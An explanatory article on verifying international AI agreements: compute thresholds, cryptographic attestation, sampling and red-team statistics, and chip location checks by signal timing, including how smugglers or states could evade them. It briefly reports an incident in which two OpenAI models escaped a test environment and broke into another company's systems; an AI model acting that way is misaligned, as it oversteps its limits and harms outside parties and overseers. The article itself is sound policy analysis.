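# Can AI Treaties Be Verified? What Technical Demonstrations Show and Where They Fall Short

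## The objection that AI agreements cannot be verified

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Nuclear treaties rely on satellites, seismometers and visiting inspectors for this. Artificial intelligence has no comparable system. Some researchers, and since the summer of 2026 many employees of the leading AI companies, want states to be able to slow or limit the most capable systems together. In practice, that mainly means the United States and China. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not limit the AI either country may build.

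The usual reply to proposals for such limits is that nobody could check them. Chris McGuire made this objection in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. "Any agreement would be impossible to verify", he wrote, adding that China would be unlikely to keep it anyway. McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and before that was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

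### Three versions of the objection

People who say AI agreements cannot be verified can mean different things. One claim is that software leaves no visible trace. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that a research program obeying an AI treaty would look exactly like one breaking it. It contrasts AI with the battleships that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited by weight: "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain."

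The objection is partly right. Satellite photographs can't show what a computer is calculating, and the size of an AI model is a poor guide to what it can do. But the objection conflates the software with the hardware it runs on. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a large training run needs chips, electricity and coordination, and data centers and their power supplies are easy to observe once someone has identified them. An agreement that limited computation rather than capability would have a rough equivalent of the tonnage limits in naval treaties, though an imperfect one, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing.

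Another version grants that some things are visible and holds that a determined state would cheat without getting caught. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, go as far as to say that Beijing favors arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. The R Street Institute's example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972: the Soviet Union signed it and immediately began a huge secret weapons program, while the states that complied saw nothing. That is a real and ugly precedent. It is also a precedent for a treaty without inspectors, since the convention, as Daley notes, still has no standing verification regime. It shows what can happen when nobody checks, which is a different thing from showing that checking fails. (The naval treaty is a weaker example still. Japan withdrew from it openly in 1934, and no inspector could have prevented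 that.)

McGuire's position is less clear. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until its lead in AI is so wide that Beijing would comply out of fear of "detection and reprisal". Beijing could only fear detection if detection were possible, so his objection seems to be that verification would fail under present conditions, while the two countries are months apart and China hopes to catch up. Most of his essay is about China's incentives, and hardly any of it is about instruments for verification.

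The last version of the objection is that even checks that work could expose secrets. The same data center may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. Daley writes that a visitor verifying its training runs might learn how fast the state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other. Daley does not oppose AI agreements, and he thinks designers could, at least in principle, separate the evidence of compliance from other information. But he calls it "conjecture" whether that would work against a state.

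### What an agreement would have to verify

Whether these objections are fatal depends on the agreement's terms. The example used here is an agreement between two rival states to declare in advance every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Each state may train any model it likes as long as it gives the other this warning. Daley considers nearly the same agreement between the United States and China.

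AI chips are processors designed to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of an AI model's computation. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers and connect them with very fast cables. People in the field call the resulting capacity "compute".

To train a model, a program feeds it vast amounts of text or other data and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. These numbers are called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and it mostly runs on the same chips as training. An operator can therefore claim that a building full of these chips is only running inference for customers, and a verifier has to check whether that is true.

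A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations above which a rule applies. The *Summary*, a plain-language guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets training limits as numbers of operations.

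Some invented round numbers show what a threshold does for the people checking it. Let the threshold be 10^26 operations, and let each chip sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The time a run takes to reach the threshold is then

time = 10^26 / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

With 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days. With 10,000 it would take more than nine months, and with 1,000 almost eight years. A cheat who wanted to finish within a year would need about 8,000 chips, so verification would not require finding every gaming computer in the country. But if better algorithms later gave the same capability for a tenth of the computation, the threshold would have to drop to 10^25, and the number of chips needed would fall to about 800. Faster chips would reduce it too. And the chips need not be in one building if the cheat can split the run among many small sites.

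In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues take the worst case on both points, assuming that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. They call the state that must show its compliance the prover and the state that examines the evidence the verifier. In the example, each country plays both roles.

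The verifier then has two tasks. The first is to check declared compute, the chips that the prover has reported. If the prover states that a data center with 20,000 chips ran one declared training run in March and otherwise did inference, the verifier needs evidence that this is true. The prover can help by keeping logs, giving inspectors access and installing equipment. The second task is to show that the prover has no undeclared stock of chips large enough to cross the threshold. The prover can help much less with this, because even if it opens every building the verifier names, it cannot show that there are no chips hidden elsewhere.

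Neither task is much use without the other. Inspectors could have flawless records from every declared chip and still miss a hidden cluster, or search thoroughly for secret data centers and still miss a forbidden run disguised as customer service at a known one.

Harack and colleagues agree with the skeptics that states could not verify rules about data-center computations if an agreement came into force today, but they think states could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put purpose-built verification devices in data centers and add a jointly checked facility for examining sensitive records. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, where they expect verification to stay limited even after such an effort. A treaty on training runs would be easier to verify, but the claim that states could do it is still a forecast. How much confidence a verifier would need,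 and against how capable a cheater, is a separate question.

### Tools for showing something without revealing it

Nearly every proposal for checking declared compute uses the same four ideas from computer security, largely because they could weaken the objection that checking would expose secrets.

A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. A prover can hand over the fingerprint of each day's training log and keep the log itself private. If an inspector asks to see the log a year later, the inspector can check it against the fingerprint and detect any changes. This check can't detect a log that was already false when the prover handed over its fingerprint.

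Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity or the software it is running. The chip signs the statement with a secret key stored inside it, and the verifier checks the signature against a matching public key. The signature is reliable only if no one else has the secret key. MIRI warns that the protections on current chips would not stop a well-funded attacker from extracting the key and using it to sign any statement in the chip's name.

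A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor designed to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Two states could agree on a test program and run it there on a secret model, which would reveal the result without revealing the model's weights. Nvidia and Apple already sell chips with such areas, but MIRI doubts that those on existing AI chips would withstand an attack by a state.

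A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the reference case, the prover might prove that the computation recorded in a committed log adds up to less than the threshold, without disclosing any of the log. The proof cannot show whether the log records everything the chips did.

All four apply only to declared machines. A chip unknown to the verifier provides no signatures or commitments to check, so cryptography alone does little to solve the problem of undeclared compute.

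### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently this was a topic for a few specialists. On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short joint statement. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such development.

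The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment work at Google. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the first-day count, which had grown to nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and found that they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause. She also connects the letter to an incident disclosed days earlier, in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

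The text they signed does not use the word "verification", but the subject comes up when one asks what the "tools" would be. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down by itself, so each wants someone neutral to confirm that the others are slowing too. Amodo (2026), in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, makes the same case for the two governments, which could use verification to pace development "without having to naively trust one another". In September, Leicht and Singer (2026) called verification tools essential in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. Singer added that the science behind them is "nascent" and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

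The official reaction came mostly after 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the July statement and called for slower gains in capability now. Asked about it the next day, President Trump allowed that there could be guardrails, blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reflects the current rivalry and may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

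Two weeks later the tone had shifted somewhat. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). On 29 September the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

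A forum and an incident line could be used for work on verification, but setting them up is not itself verification work. Outside groups have been trying to put verification on the agenda. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to take up pacing in their talks, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

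### The candidate demonstrations

Meanwhile researchers and engineers have proposed, and in some cases built, ways of doing parts of the job. For declared compute the candidates are:

- locating chips, by timing how long each one takes to answer signals from servers at known places;
- reporting use from the hardware, so that chips or devices attached to them record what work they do;
- proving how a model was trained, from commitments that the developer makes along the way;
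- recording the traffic inside a data center and recomputing a sample of the work on machines that both sides trust;
- checking claims about a model while its weights stay secret.

The verifier can search for undeclared chips and data centers by checking satellite images, power use and chip supply chain records. Mock inspections, in which one team plays the host and another the visitors, are relevant to both tasks. Arms controllers have long run them at nuclear sites.

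## What a successful test proves, and against which adversary

Any of these methods could work in a demonstration and still be useless in a treaty. When engineers time signals to a chip in a friendly company's data center, they learn whether the timing works, but not whether it would work against someone trying to fool them. The United States and China would each need to know whether the other government, with help from its intelligence services and chip industry, could finish an undeclared training run undetected. Treaty-grade assurance is confidence that a verification system would catch a consequential violation by a state using its full resources.

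*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "treaty-grade" for the highest of four levels of assurance that an audit of an AI company could give. At the level below it, auditors spend years inside the company, see every model and monitor its computing continuously. They might conclude that there were "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", the finding the two states in the example want. But they would be assuming that their monitoring equipment works as intended and that nobody tampered with the chips before delivery. The paper concedes that a very skeptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high. At the top level, auditors also test those assumptions by taking sample chips apart, inspecting sites at short notice and having independent red teams try to defeat the verification equipment to find its weaknesses.

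Treaty-grade assurance is a high standard, but it still leaves gaps, such as an evasion technique nobody has thought of. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear history to argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The level of assurance states demand also depends partly on politics. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements in *Trust but Quantify* and found that verification was stricter on average for more dangerous weapons, though the politics of the negotiations better explained several exceptions.

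### Three kinds of opponent

A threat model lists what an attacker is assumed to be able and willing to do. Without one, "secure" has no definite meaning.

The easiest adversary is a cooperative operator, who may make mistakes but does not lie. Much of the practical experience so far comes from working with cooperative operators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND study (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, all of whom wanted the pilot to work, ran confidential safety tests on protected hardware.

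A smuggler who diverts chips past export controls is harder to deal with, because they can forge paperwork, set up shell companies and perhaps alter a chip's software. But smugglers can't order a chip manufacturer to build in a secret flaw, and because they want a profit, they give up once defeating a safeguard costs more than the chips are worth.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes that a government and all its domestic companies are colluding and have the most advanced hacking skills in the world. Under those assumptions, neither side trusts any digital chip it did not make in its own country, even after inspecting it. Several of the 18 experts Baker and colleagues interviewed pointed out that this is unusual. Ordinary computer security nearly always trusts somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud company.

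Cankaya is just as suspicious of the verifier, who may want to use the monitoring equipment to steal model weights. A red team therefore has to play both a prover hiding a training run and a verifier smuggling secrets out. A system that passes only one of these tests would be unacceptable to one of the parties.

### From prototype to deployment

A lab prototype shows that a method is possible. Its builders run it on a few machines, choose the workloads and already know the right answer. That is a reasonable way to begin, but it leaves nearly every question about cheating unanswered.

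The next step is an attacked pilot, in which an independent red team tries to defeat a complete verification system installed on working hardware. This tests whether the parts work together under realistic loads and whether a skilled outsider can get around them. It also provides figures for cost and false alarms. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to install. Amodo, a hardware firm in Sheffield, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips, and the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed with a government-funded red team.

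A pilot in one country does little to convince its rival, which has good reason to suspect equipment that the other side selected. In a joint trial, rival states each bring their own engineers and devices to see whether both sides accept the same evidence. Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, asks Britain to host such experiments and points to the one the United States and the Soviet Union held on nuclear tests. The drawback of joint trials is that each government learns in detail how the equipment works.

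Deployment adds problems of scale. Baker and colleagues estimate that accurate monitoring from outside the chips may take one device per AI chip, which means making and installing millions. Every factory, delivery and repair visit is another opportunity to tamper with them. Years of operation can settle doubts about reliability and cost, but not about whether somebody has cheated successfully, because successful cheating leaves nothing in the records.

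Baker and colleagues recommend pilots, then world-class red teaming, then manufacture, which is much the same order without the joint trial. They put pilots before red teaming because few organizations can attack a system as well as a state can, and it would be a waste to use them on designs that ordinary testing could have ruled out.

### A cheat who wants to stay hidden

A verifier probably cannot make every treaty violation physically impossible, but cryptographers have a less demanding standard. They used to assume that a dishonest participant in a shared computation either follows the rules while trying to learn secrets or breaks them in any way possible. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed a third kind, the covert adversary, who cheats only if unlikely to be caught. A protocol designed for this adversary guarantees a minimum chance of detecting cheating,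 which Nargis and Hasan call the deterrence factor in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*. Such protocols are also much more efficient than those that must withstand any attack.

Cankaya applies the idea to treaties. A state that has signed an agreement and cheats on it presumably wants to keep the cheating secret. An open attacker can fail a thousand times and try again, but a covert one loses on the first failure that the other side notices. Cheating does not pay when

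chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If a state would lose twice as much from exposure as it hoped to gain from cheating, a detection chance just above 50 percent is enough to deter it, which is far less than perfect security would require. But the covert model makes the engineering easier only if the prover fears the penalty. If a government believes that one secret training run would give it a permanent lead, worth ten times any penalty its rival could impose, even certain detection would not deter it.

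### How many checks are enough

The chance of detection often comes from random sampling. Each day the prover hands over hash commitments covering every job its chips ran. Only then does the verifier choose which jobs to examine, so the prover can't tidy up just those. Suppose a share p of the jobs break the rules. One random check misses the violation with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Hence

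chance of catching the violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of jobs violate the treaty and inspectors check 300 jobs at random, the chance that their sample includes at least one violation is about 95 percent. That chance is almost the same whether there are a hundred thousand jobs in total or ten million.

If each check recognizes a violation only half the time, the effective share falls to 0.5 percent and the chance of detection falls to about 78 percent. The verifier could raise it back to 95 percent by doubling the number of checks to roughly 600.

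Adding more checks works only if the misses are independent, like coin tosses. Suppose instead there is a 50 percent chance that the prover has found a trick that fools every check. If the checks would otherwise detect a violation 95 percent of the time, the overall chance of detection is about 48 percent, and no number of extra checks can raise it above 50 percent. Red teams are mainly useful for finding such tricks.

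Small violations are harder to detect. If a data center runs a million jobs in a month and only ten of them, all on one server, break the rules, 300 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding any of the ten. Reaching 95 percent would take about 300,000 checks.

Sampling works very well for limits on large training runs. A training run that crosses the example threshold of 10^26 operations within a year needs about 8,000 chips. In a data center with 20,000 chips, that is 40 percent of the work, and ten reliable checks would catch it more than 99 times in 100. Even if the cheat spread the run over a million declared chips, 300 checks would have a 91 percent chance of catching it. Sampling works much less well for a ban on particular uses of a model, because a few forbidden jobs may be enough to do the damage. Cankaya regards a prover running an approved model for a prohibited purpose as the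 hardest case. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because small violations are hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

None of these percentages apply to chips outside the sample. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the weakest check roughly determines how strong the whole system is. If the verifier would catch 95 percent of violations on declared chips but find only 30 percent of hidden data centers, a cheater would build a hidden data center and face a 30 percent chance of being caught.

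### Rehearsing the attack in secret

The covert model depends on a cheater risking exposure at every attempt. Cankaya objects that a state can build a replica of the verification system and practice there, where failures have no consequences. The state would use an attack on the real system only after it had worked reliably on the replica.

The sampling formula shows how much rehearsal could help a cheat. Suppose the cheat has to repeat an attack on 300 days to finish a training run. If the attack fails visibly one time in a hundred, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one failure. If rehearsal brings the failure rate down to one in ten thousand, that chance falls to 3 percent.

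Cankaya answers that the attacker would have to defeat every layer of the defense at once, on every attempt. The attacker would have to keep a monitor producing false records that survive later checks, because the verifier would notice missing records if it were switched off. This is a good answer if the layers differ, for instance if each side makes its own monitoring chips and the attacker can't obtain the other side's, but it is weaker if the layers share a component or a supplier. A replica also can't reproduce a surprise visit or an employee who decides to talk.

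Publishing the design helps red teams find flaws but also helps the prover build an accurate replica. Baker and colleagues suggest letting outsiders examine some parts of the system while the verifier keeps others confidential. But the prover won't want unknown equipment near its models, which limits how much the verifier can keep secret.

### False alarms and attribution

The discussion so far has assumed that every alarm is correct. Suppose instead that a check on an honest job wrongly reports a mismatch one time in a thousand. An honest state would then have a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm in an audit of 300 jobs. With monthly audits, it would almost certainly have one within a year.

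If the verifier ignored single mismatches and acted only on two or more, false alarms would fall to about 4 percent of audits, but the chance of catching the 1 percent violation would also fall, from 95 to about 80 percent. A laboratory test report is therefore incomplete unless it gives the false-alarm rate along with the number of violations caught.

False alarms can have mundane causes. Cankaya mentions cosmic rays that flip a bit in memory and software that misjudges an unusual case. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every such error as cheating, but if both sides get used to dismissing anomalies as glitches, real cheating can go unnoticed. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical false alarms before deployment and agree on investigative steps that end in a finding of error or malice. Baker and colleagues list steps that start with a request for clarification,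 move to a focused investigation and then more intrusive checks, and end with a temporary shutdown of the chips or a partial penalty.

A verifier also has to determine who committed a violation, which could be a cloud company, one of its customers or the government. Baker and colleagues propose requiring companies and governments to report violations that they would be likely to notice before a foreign verifier does, and treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity. That is a sensible incentive, but a government that missed a violation would look just like one that concealed it.

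A verifier that is sure of its evidence may still be unable to convince anyone else. In cryptography's basic covert model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing its own secrets, and that a cheater cannot forge to frame someone innocent. In a treaty, a similar certificate might prove that a particular data center had submitted contradictory records, but not who ordered the deception.

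### How much a red team's failure is worth

If a red team attacks a pilot and fails, the verifier can use Bayes' rule to work out how much more confident it should be. The answer depends heavily on how good the team is. The numbers here are invented.

Before the test, the verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system is sound, meaning that it would really catch a consequential violation. A sound system passes the test 90 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent covers things like a faulty installation. A weak red team overlooks the flaws of an unsound system half the time, so an unsound system passes 50 percent of the time. After a pass,

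chance that the system is sound = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58, or about 31 percent.

Although the system passed, it is still more likely than not to be unsound. If it had instead been tested by a much better team, one that an unsound system gets past only 10 percent of the time, the denominator would shrink to 0.18 + 0.08, and a pass would raise the chance that the system is sound to about 69 percent.

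Four weak teams would all have to fail independently to match the evidence from the strong one. In practice their failures would not be independent, because teams with similar training try similar things and overlook the same flaws. A successful attack is informative whichever team carries it out. If the weak team breaks the system, the chance that it was sound drops to about 5 percent. The designers can then repair the flaw, but the repaired system needs a new test.

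"Survived red teaming" means little unless we know the team's skill, budget and time, and whether it could open the devices or practice on copies. Milton thinks early development should happen in public but that red teaming needs people with experience of state-level hacking, most of whom work for intelligence agencies. An agency that finds a flaw in equipment its rival will also use has a reason to keep it secret, which is an argument for having more than one country do the testing.

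### How ready the field is

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The researchers found plausible responses to every evasion method they could identify, but they still conclude that states could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They don't say how many years that would take. The human layers could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, but a secret project may need fewer as AI takes over more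 of the work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Most of the highly feasible ones help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms a treaty most needs, including meters on chips and proofs of how a model was trained, are still in research and development.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that audits at their third level might be feasible by early 2027 and treaty-grade audits by late 2027, in both cases only "if significant investments begin soon". They called both dates uncertain. Harack and colleagues allowed five years of serious effort to make agreements between states verifiable.

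There is little sign of investment on the scale those dates assume. In August, Milton estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide were working full-time on technical verification and that total spending on research aimed at international coordination had been under £15 million. Milton runs Amodo and acknowledges an interest in attracting government support, but the grants that Baker and colleagues list are also small, at $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025, not all of it for verification. The 2027 dates look optimistic unless funding has grown sharply since the summer.

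In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview dated 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. In David's view, states that agreed to halt training now would most likely have to switch off their data centers, and inspectors and satellites would check that nobody turned them back on. Better tools would let the data centers run again for permitted work, so signatories would give up much less.

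## Locating AI chips by signal delay

Timing signals to chips is probably closer to large-scale use than any other method proposed for checking declared compute. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would require some of its foreign customers to use software that helps verify where their chips are. The purpose is to catch smugglers, and no treaty that the software could help verify has been agreed yet. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, so smugglers buy them through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes shipments that range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The largest would be enough for the undeclared training run in the treaty example, which needs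 about 8,000 chips to finish within a year.

GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of many data centers, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) puts the cost of faking them at about $200. Phone networks can locate a device to within 50 to 500 meters, but they are also easy to manipulate, and a chip would usually need an antenna to use them. Signal delay is much less precise, locating a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km, but it is harder to fake.

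### How the timing works

A landmark is a server whose location the verifier knows. It sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and times how long the chip takes to sign the number with its secret key and return the signature. The landmark then checks the signature. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new every time, and no other machine should be able to produce it because only that chip should hold the key.

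No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Light in ordinary glass fiber moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time, or 150 km if the signal travels at the full speed of light.

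Suppose a company declares a chip in Kuala Lumpur and the verifier has a landmark in the same city. If the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away over fiber and at most 450 km away by any route, so it cannot be in China. If a smuggler has moved the chip 2,500 km away, roughly the distance to Shenzhen, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds over fiber, even if the cable were perfectly straight and had no equipment along it. Radio links and a newer type of hollow fiber carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, but the reply would still take about 17 milliseconds.

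The smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds may come from a chip 4,000 km away, or from a nearby chip whose owner delayed the signal. The measurement therefore establishes only the chip's maximum distance from the landmark. Network congestion also only adds time, so the landmark can repeat the challenge many times and use the fastest reply.

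Landmarks in several cities each give a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them. An operator can enlarge the circles by delaying the replies, but the chip will still be inside them. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out, a deliberately slowed chip might seem to be almost anywhere on the globe, which would be a reason to investigate.

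Some location systems treat each delay as an estimate of distance rather than an upper limit. This gives a single point on the map, but an operator can move that point by delaying signals to different landmarks by different amounts. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) mentions that people can evade delay-based location when investigators use it against them. In 2024, IAPS thought that checking that a chip is not in a forbidden country was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that finding a chip that could be anywhere still involved several unsolved problems.

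### What companies have built

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip. According to Transformer, the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a verifier might not have to build its own network. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites the H100 demonstrations as a sign that the technology is feasible.

In December 2025, a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today said Nvidia had been privately demonstrating its own version, an optional program. An Nvidia official said it would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to give a rough location, about as accurate as other internet services provide.

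Nvidia has since released its monitoring software, called Fleet Intelligence. Operators install a free, open-source program on the computers that house their chips, and it sends Nvidia data such as temperature, power use and faults. Once a day, or on demand, the chip also signs a statement about its identity and configuration. Nvidia's launch post gives no figure for location accuracy. According to the post, only the two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support signed statements. The software can monitor the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper family, but can't get signed statements from it, even though the early demonstrations ran on H100s.

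The November requirement applies to non-US "neoclouds", which are companies that rent out AI chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts or give a total from which to calculate the share covered. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that the software was meant to help detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

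The software has run on a hundred thousand chips, far beyond the scale of a laboratory prototype. But the customers chose to install it, and most presumably had nothing to hide, so this deployment doesn't show how well the system would work against a customer with something to hide. A pilot in which people try to defeat the system would test that.

### CSET's proposed system

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses how the US government could use location checks to enforce export controls. It compares methods by whether officials could verify the results, how accurate and secure the methods are, and how easily officials could repeat them. Timed pings and physical inspections did best, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail chips in. CSET recommends using both, with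 inspectors following up suspicious cases. Pings cost less than inspections and are easier to scale as the number of chips grows.

A single organization would keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. A third party with no commercial interest in the results would run the landmarks. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would certify that third party. CSET suggests letting companies choose their own method at first and having the bureau decide after a test period whether to require a specific one.

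CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Earlier estimates vary widely. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, excluding inspectors' pay. Even the higher figure is small compared with the price of the chips. AI Frontiers mentions a smuggling operation that moved just over 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia.

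CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks people have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. In fiber, 32 km adds about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so an unexplained delay that small can throw off the distance estimate by the full 32 km.

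### How an operator could cheat

A relay doesn't help a smuggler much by itself. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur passes each challenge on to the chip in Shenzhen, the signal still has to make the whole trip, so the reply takes at least 25 milliseconds over fiber. But if the smuggler has copied the chip's secret key to the Kuala Lumpur computer, that computer can sign the challenge itself and answer within a few milliseconds, while the real chip runs elsewhere. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and difficult to remove, though an attacker with specialized laboratory equipment might manage it.

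Relays help smugglers more when the verifier allows extra time for replies. Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path, so replies may take several times the physical minimum even when a chip is where it should be. Suppose the nearest landmark to the Kuala Lumpur data center is in Singapore, about 300 km away, and replies from the data center usually take 15 milliseconds instead of the minimum of 3. To avoid false alarms, the verifier accepts any reply that takes under 30 milliseconds. A chip in southern China would then pass if the smuggler had a fast enough private line. IAPS warns that an adversary could use "dark" fiber, meaning cables that nobody else is using, to avoid the congestion and detours that slow ordinary traffic.

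The verifier can reduce this slack by placing landmarks closer to the chips. When the nearest landmark is 1,000 km away, even a perfect measurement can only place a chip within a circle at least 1,000 km in radius. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and a system aimed only at the main smuggling routes would need fewer.

The landmarks have to be genuine, though. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus describes how an owner can fool a chip that measures its own distance to the landmarks. The owner sets up machines inside a private data center that impersonate Google's servers, and the chip records a short distance to "Google" wherever it is. This trick fails if the servers also have to sign their messages.

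The simplest way to evade location checks is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A chip can train a model offline, and it keeps working if it stops answering challenges. The verifier then knows that the chip is silent but not whether it broke, was put in storage or was moved to Shenzhen. IAPS lists silent chips among the suspicious patterns that regulators could investigate. This is practical as long as few chips are silent. In the treaty example, if a prover has declared a million chips and 1 percent are silent at any given time because of faults and maintenance, someone would have to inspect 10,000 chips in person, which is more than a cheat needs to cross the threshold within a year.

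A chip may also be in a permitted location but used by someone who isn't permitted to use it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. Nvidia's rollout has weakened that objection, but the one about who is using the chip still holds.

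### Fingerprinting a chip instead of trusting its key

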